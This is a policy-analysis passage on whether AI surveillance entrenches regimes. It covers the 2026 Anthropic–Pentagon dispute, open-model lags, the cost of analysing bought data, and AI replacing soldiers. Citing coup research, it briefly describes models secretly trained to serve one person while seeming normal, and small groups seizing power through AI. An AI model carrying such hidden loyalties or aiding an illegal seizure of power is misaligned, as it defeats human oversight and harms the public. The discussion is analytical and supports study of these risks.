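No record of past survival can show that a regime is permanent. Beraja and colleagues write that AI innovation "entrenches the regime", but what they measured was less unrest, not the failure of every ordinary means of removal. Suppose that ten regimes with advanced surveillance all survived for ten years. If each had a 3 per cent chance of falling every year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no falls, so the record could not firmly rule out a risk that high. Over 30 years, the same risk gives each regime a

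1 − 0.97³⁰ = 60 per cent

chance of falling. Claims about irreversible rule therefore depend on theory, and especially on whether machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to obey.

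## Whether control of the frontier serves repression or the denial of rivals

In early 2026 the US military wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without two limits the company had set. The resulting dispute is the best public example of a government and the owner of a frontier model disagreeing over surveillance, and it produced the clearest arguments on both sides about whether repression requires frontier models.

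### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was then the only one of these companies' models working on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human.

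In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a little-known site's summary of a court opinion, says Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) says the department had threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk and to use a 1950 law to force it to drop the limits. He pointed out that the department was treating Claude as both a danger to the country and essential to it.

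OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where the company runs its filters, and OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reported that the deal didn't explicitly rule out surveillance with data bought from companies. On 2 March OpenAI added a clause that bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with bought data. An OpenAI employee notes on Windows on Theory that the contract does not cover the FBI or the immigration service.

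Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work, but most other customers were unaffected, as Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on one partner was irresponsible and that the Pentagon now had both open and proprietary models.

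Anthropic has since won one court case and lost another, because the government had used two different laws against it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court threw out one designation in August, finding that the government was punishing the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges pointed to an agency where the model had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to a warning from Anthropic that one operation under consideration would break its terms. They thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse a request during a battle and that people might die as a result.

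On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The supply chain risk label stands for now. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities".

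The Pentagon replaced its supplier quickly. It made one new deal the day after the refusal and had signed up eight companies within nine weeks. But most of these companies sell or host frontier models, so the case doesn't show that a weaker model would have been enough. It also doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to watch Americans. Officials said the law already forbade that, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the dispute was mostly about "personalities and politics".

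Michael did treat one Anthropic model, Mythos, differently. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and in May he called it "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. This fits the test results in the previous sections, where the best models had the clearest advantage in cyber.

### Would an open model have been enough?

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* that a government doesn't need to win a dispute like this. He supposes that the best closed models of early 2027 could run mass surveillance if someone removed their safeguards. He expects open models to be able to do the same by late 2027, or 2028 at the latest. A government that is refused a closed model can then download an open one that is "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed".

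His dates depend on the capability lag, which is four months on Epoch AI's combined index and eight to ten months on the private tests in *How far behind are open models*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In the test that may be most relevant to cameras, Epoch AI asked models about 60 photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture, and open models were about seven months behind.

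The table shows when an open model would catch up if a closed one became good enough in February 2027.

| Estimate | Lag | Open model good enough by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, combined index | 4 months | June 2027 |
| Epoch AI, furniture photographs | about 7 months | September 2027 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | October 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months | October–December 2027 |

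A four-month lag is probably too short. Epoch AI says the open models were eight points behind on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. Scores for single models are also imprecise. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but its plausible range is 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5. Even so, all four estimates fall within 2027, so Patel's dates are consistent with both the shortest and the longest lag.

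He also assumes that companies will keep publishing good models. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service, although both companies have published leading models before. If every company stopped publishing, governments would still have the models they already downloaded. Gemma 4, which judged posts with pictures in the Bluesky experiment, can already describe a camera frame.

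A refusal therefore delays a government by between four and ten months, and the value of the delay depends on what else happens in that time. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills were still pending in July 2026. Congress had not passed such a law in two years, so a few extra months may not help much. Patel nevertheless praises Anthropic for refusing, because he thinks the refusal helps to establish that Americans don't accept this kind of surveillance.

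A company that runs its own model can do more than refuse at the start, because it can also watch for misuse later. Windows on Theory argues that filters don't have to be perfect to stop mass surveillance, since it takes so many requests. Suppose that a filter notices only one forbidden request in 10,000. An official who asks about one person will almost certainly get away with it, but an agency that asks about a million people will set off the filter about

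1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 times.

This protection fails if the government runs an open model on its own chips, or if the company sees the alarms and does nothing.

### What the best models add to bought data

In arguing for caution, Amodei notes that the US government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, but he writes that powerful AI can assemble many such records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for huge numbers of people.

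The US government already has plenty of data to assemble. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that parts of the military have bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. US Special Operations Command bought location data from phone apps, including a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads. The Supreme Court has ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over location records, and in June 2026 it extended this to records covering even a short time. The agencies say the rule doesn't apply to data they buy.

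If each of the 100 billion records is 30 tokens, having a cheap model read all of them costs

100 billion × 30 × $0.10 ÷ 1 million = $300,000 a day,

or about $110 million a year. Reading 100,000 tokens about each of roughly 270 million American adults, at the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier for a strong model, would cost $135 million. During the Vietnam War the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch and infiltrate protest groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A strong model could read the same amount about each of those people for $50,000, though it couldn't attend their meetings.

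The US government could easily pay for a frontier model at these prices, but it may not need one. Investigators combined databases long before language models existed. Just Security describes how the immigration service used a tool from the software company Palantir to connect people through details that appear in several databases, such as a name or phone number. Language models can also link records that share no such detail, by comparing what people write and how they write it. They can read unsorted reports and transcripts, and an analyst can ask them vague questions, such as who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against the immigration service.

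Open models can probably do the linking already, since Lermen and colleagues identified anonymous accounts with models from 2025. A frontier model should help most with the vague questions, because their answers depend on weak clues, but these answers are also the hardest to check. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that they were right by 20 to 60 per cent. A government that wants to find hidden organisers would gain from a model that makes fewer mistakes, while one that mainly wants to frighten people can tolerate the mistakes and use a cheaper model.

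Amodei makes a strong case that AI changes what bought data can reveal. His case that this requires a frontier model is much weaker, and he doesn't say in his statement how powerful the AI has to be.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Even a government that knows everything about its opponents needs people to act against them. Patel recalls that East German border guards refused to shoot at the crowds in 1989, and the regime collapsed. He expects AI to do almost all military and government work within 20 years, which would leave few people who could refuse.

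In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could let a small group seize power without the help that coups have always needed. A head of state could deploy AI soldiers and officials loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve a particular person but seem normal until the coup. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

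A simple calculation shows how much of a force a ruler would have to replace. Let *m* be the share of the force that consists of machines, and *q* the share of the remaining humans who would obey an order to shoot. If the machines always obey, the share of the whole force that obeys is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*.

Suppose a crackdown needs 70 per cent of the force and only 40 per cent of the humans would obey. It fails with an all-human force but succeeds once half the force is machines, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. But if the machines all run the same model, and that model has a flaw or someone has trained it to refuse such orders, they all fail together and only 20 per cent of the force is left. The ruler would then depend completely on whoever trained the model, instead of on thousands of soldiers.

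The reasoning in the Anthropic case therefore matters beyond the contract. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges thought Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A commander has good reason to want a model that won't stop working mid-battle, but a government that buys only models that never refuse gives up the protection against illegal orders that a reluctant soldier provides.

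Windows on Theory argues that an AI bureaucracy would not need "Nobel laureate" intelligence, and that current models can already do much of the US tax agency's work, or nearly can. A tax agency staffed by AI could audit the leader's enemies on a large scale. Even a model that would refuse to persecute anyone might not recognise the persecution, because it sees one file at a time and has no information about why its superiors chose that person. A human clerk who reads the news might notice that all the names belong to the opposition.

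Replacing soldiers is much harder. Amodei wrote in February that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Windows on Theory adds that a large model in a distant data centre is poorly suited to a drone, which has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. The model that aims the weapon therefore has to be small enough to run on board. A ruler who wanted a robot army would need factories and years of testing more than he would need a frontier data centre. Training the army's models might well take frontier compute, but this is a guess, because nobody has built such an army.

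*AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what could follow if AI could do all the mental work that people do. Human regimes change because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AI official doesn't age, and the regime can store exact copies of it in several places and compare them regularly. Suppose that there are five copies and that each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. If the regime restores damaged copies from the majority, it loses the original only when at least three fail in the same year, which has a probability of about

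10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 years. The copies would have to fail independently, so this offers no protection against an enemy who can alter all of them at once.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a regime like this could last for millions of years or more, provided that nobody outside could overthrow it. Their argument therefore leads from repression to the denial of rivals, because a ruler could replace every official and still lose to a foreign army with better AI.

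### How a lead could keep rivals behind

A country or company with the best AI can use it to improve its next AI. Suppose that the frontier rises by 12 points a year on an index like Epoch AI's, and that a rival is eight points behind, or eight months. If the leader's models speed up its research so that it gains 36 points a year while the rival still gains 12, the gap after one year is

8 + 36 − 12 = 32 points.

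The rival would need two years and eight months to cover that distance at its own pace.

There are reasons to doubt that the gap would grow this fast. The rival can use AI in its own research, hire people from the leader, and train its models on answers from the leader's models. Experiments also take time and chips, however quickly an AI thinks of them. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for 2026, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has been growing since January 2025. The leaders have therefore extended their lead somewhat, but by far less than two years. If they start to keep their best models to themselves, rivals will find it harder to learn from them, and tests of public models will understate the gap.

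Cyber operations could turn a small lead into a larger one more directly. A leader that breaks into a rival's data centre can copy its model, damage its training data or spoil a training run that took months. Open models trail by six or seven months on cyber tasks, which may be long enough for such an attack, especially if the rival doesn't notice it. But the attacker has to find a way into one particular data centre, and the rival can disconnect its most important machines from the internet or start again from a backup.

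Better weapons are the most speculative route. AI might help a country find hidden submarines or shoot down missiles, and the country could then threaten rivals with less fear of retaliation. Such weapons take years to build and test, and rivals would see some of the preparations. A nuclear-armed rival might threaten to attack before the new system was ready.

All three methods depend on being better than someone else, so frontier models matter more here than in surveillance. Last year's best cyber weapon may fail against a rival who has caught up, while a camera system that was good enough last year still works.

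### What denial requires

The United States already limits sales of new chips to China, but its control is incomplete. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of H200 chips case by case, and China also makes its own chips.

Knowing where chips go after they are sold is much harder. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require sellers to build location verification into their chips. No government required this at the end of that year.

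There are no comparable limits on published models. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most capable closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A new American law would not cover many of the best open models, because the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish them. Companies with closed models can at least refuse to serve foreign customers. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

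Denial also needs foreign help, since no country makes advanced chips alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell those machines to China. Japan restricts exports of other chipmaking equipment. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's best AI chips. These governments cooperate with Washington now, but each has its own companies to protect and could stop cooperating.

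| Requirement | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control of new chips | US export licences | Exceptions, smuggling, Chinese chips |
| Knowledge of chips already sold | Some investigations and voluntary checks | No required tracking |
| Limits on published models | Almost nothing | Many of the best open models are Chinese |
| Foreign cooperation | Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment | Depends on each government's interests |

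Chip controls can slow a rival's frontier research yet do almost nothing to protect the people it governs from repression. Suppose a state wants 500,000 chips and the controls stop nine out of ten. The remaining 50,000 are a thirtieth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the state would struggle to compete at the frontier. But that is still over twenty times the 2,300 chips that would be enough to read every message in the report's opening example.

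### A small autocracy that imports its AI

A government that rents its AI or buys it from abroad could still read all its citizens' messages. In a country of ten million people, this would take about 460 chips at the rate in the opening example, which would cost $18 million at $40,000 each. The government could run an open model on them, so no AI company could stop it by refusing to provide a model. Having its own frontier model would add very little to its ability to do this.

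It would add something to hacking, but open models are already useful there. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A small autocracy could afford that, but it would still need someone who knew how to use the attacks.

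The government's main weakness is its dependence on foreign suppliers. Like Myanmar, it needs them for engineers, spare parts and updated lists of VPN servers. If it imported robot soldiers, the supplier could disable them or give them secret instructions, so a cautious dictator might prefer human guards. Opponents would gain more from pressure on these suppliers than from limits on frontier models, but Microsoft's withdrawal from the Israeli archive shows that a customer can move its data before the supplier cuts it off. Opponents would also need money for circumvention tools, phones that still get updates, and some way to communicate during a shutdown.

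### A large state with its own chips

A state with its own chips and AI companies doesn't have to worry about any of this. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has capacity equal to about 105,000 H100s. Reading the messages of 1.4 billion people at the opening example's rate would take about 64,000, so this one data centre could do it despite being well below the frontier. A frontier lead would help the Chinese state more in competing with the United States than in controlling its own citizens. At home, a better model would mainly help it find opponents who leave few clues and break into well-protected phones.

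Chip controls can't give Chinese dissidents much protection, because the state already has more than enough chips to watch them. Dissidents need foreign services that the police can't search and software without known flaws. Above all, they need people inside the system who are willing to leak documents or delay orders, because encryption can't stop an arrest.

The United States is also a large state with its own chips, and its citizens have courts, a free press and elections to protect them. Some of these protections work only if people find out what the government is doing. The public learned how the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the documents in 2013. If AI did the analysis, fewer people could leak. Just Security adds that the rules on national security AI relied almost entirely on internal oversight, and that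 the Trump administration replaced them in June 2026 with a promise, without details, to respect the law.

Resistance in a country like this would require a law on bought data and outside inspectors who can read the records of what officials asked the models to do. A company's refusal can help for a few months, but Patel lists many ways a government can pressure the company. The government decides permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law, and can pressure the firms that supply the company's chips.

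### One holder of most frontier compute

Suppose one government or company controls eight million of the world's ten million most advanced chips. It could run research, cyber operations and military planning on a scale nobody else could match, and refuse to let anyone else use its best models. Reading messages still wouldn't require those chips.

The other two million chips are more than Colossus 2 has, so their owners could train a frontier model if they worked together. If the chips are divided equally among 20 rivals who don't trust one another, each has only 100,000. The holder therefore has a strong interest in keeping its rivals apart, for example by offering some of them cheap access to its models.

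In this case the same AI could serve both denial and repression. The holder could use it to keep foreign rivals behind and to replace the officials and soldiers at home who might refuse orders. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties would also be rivals in this sense, because they could not check what the holder's models were doing if they had only much weaker ones. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups, testing models for hidden loyalties, and setting rules that stop AI systems from helping anyone seize power illegally.

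Better encryption would do little against a holder like this. Opponents would need other owners of large amounts of compute, inside and outside the country, before the lead became too large to close. Splitting up the compute is risky because every additional owner could misuse it too. Splitting it up also becomes harder with time, since a holder with most of the chips can use its AI to resist attempts to take them away.
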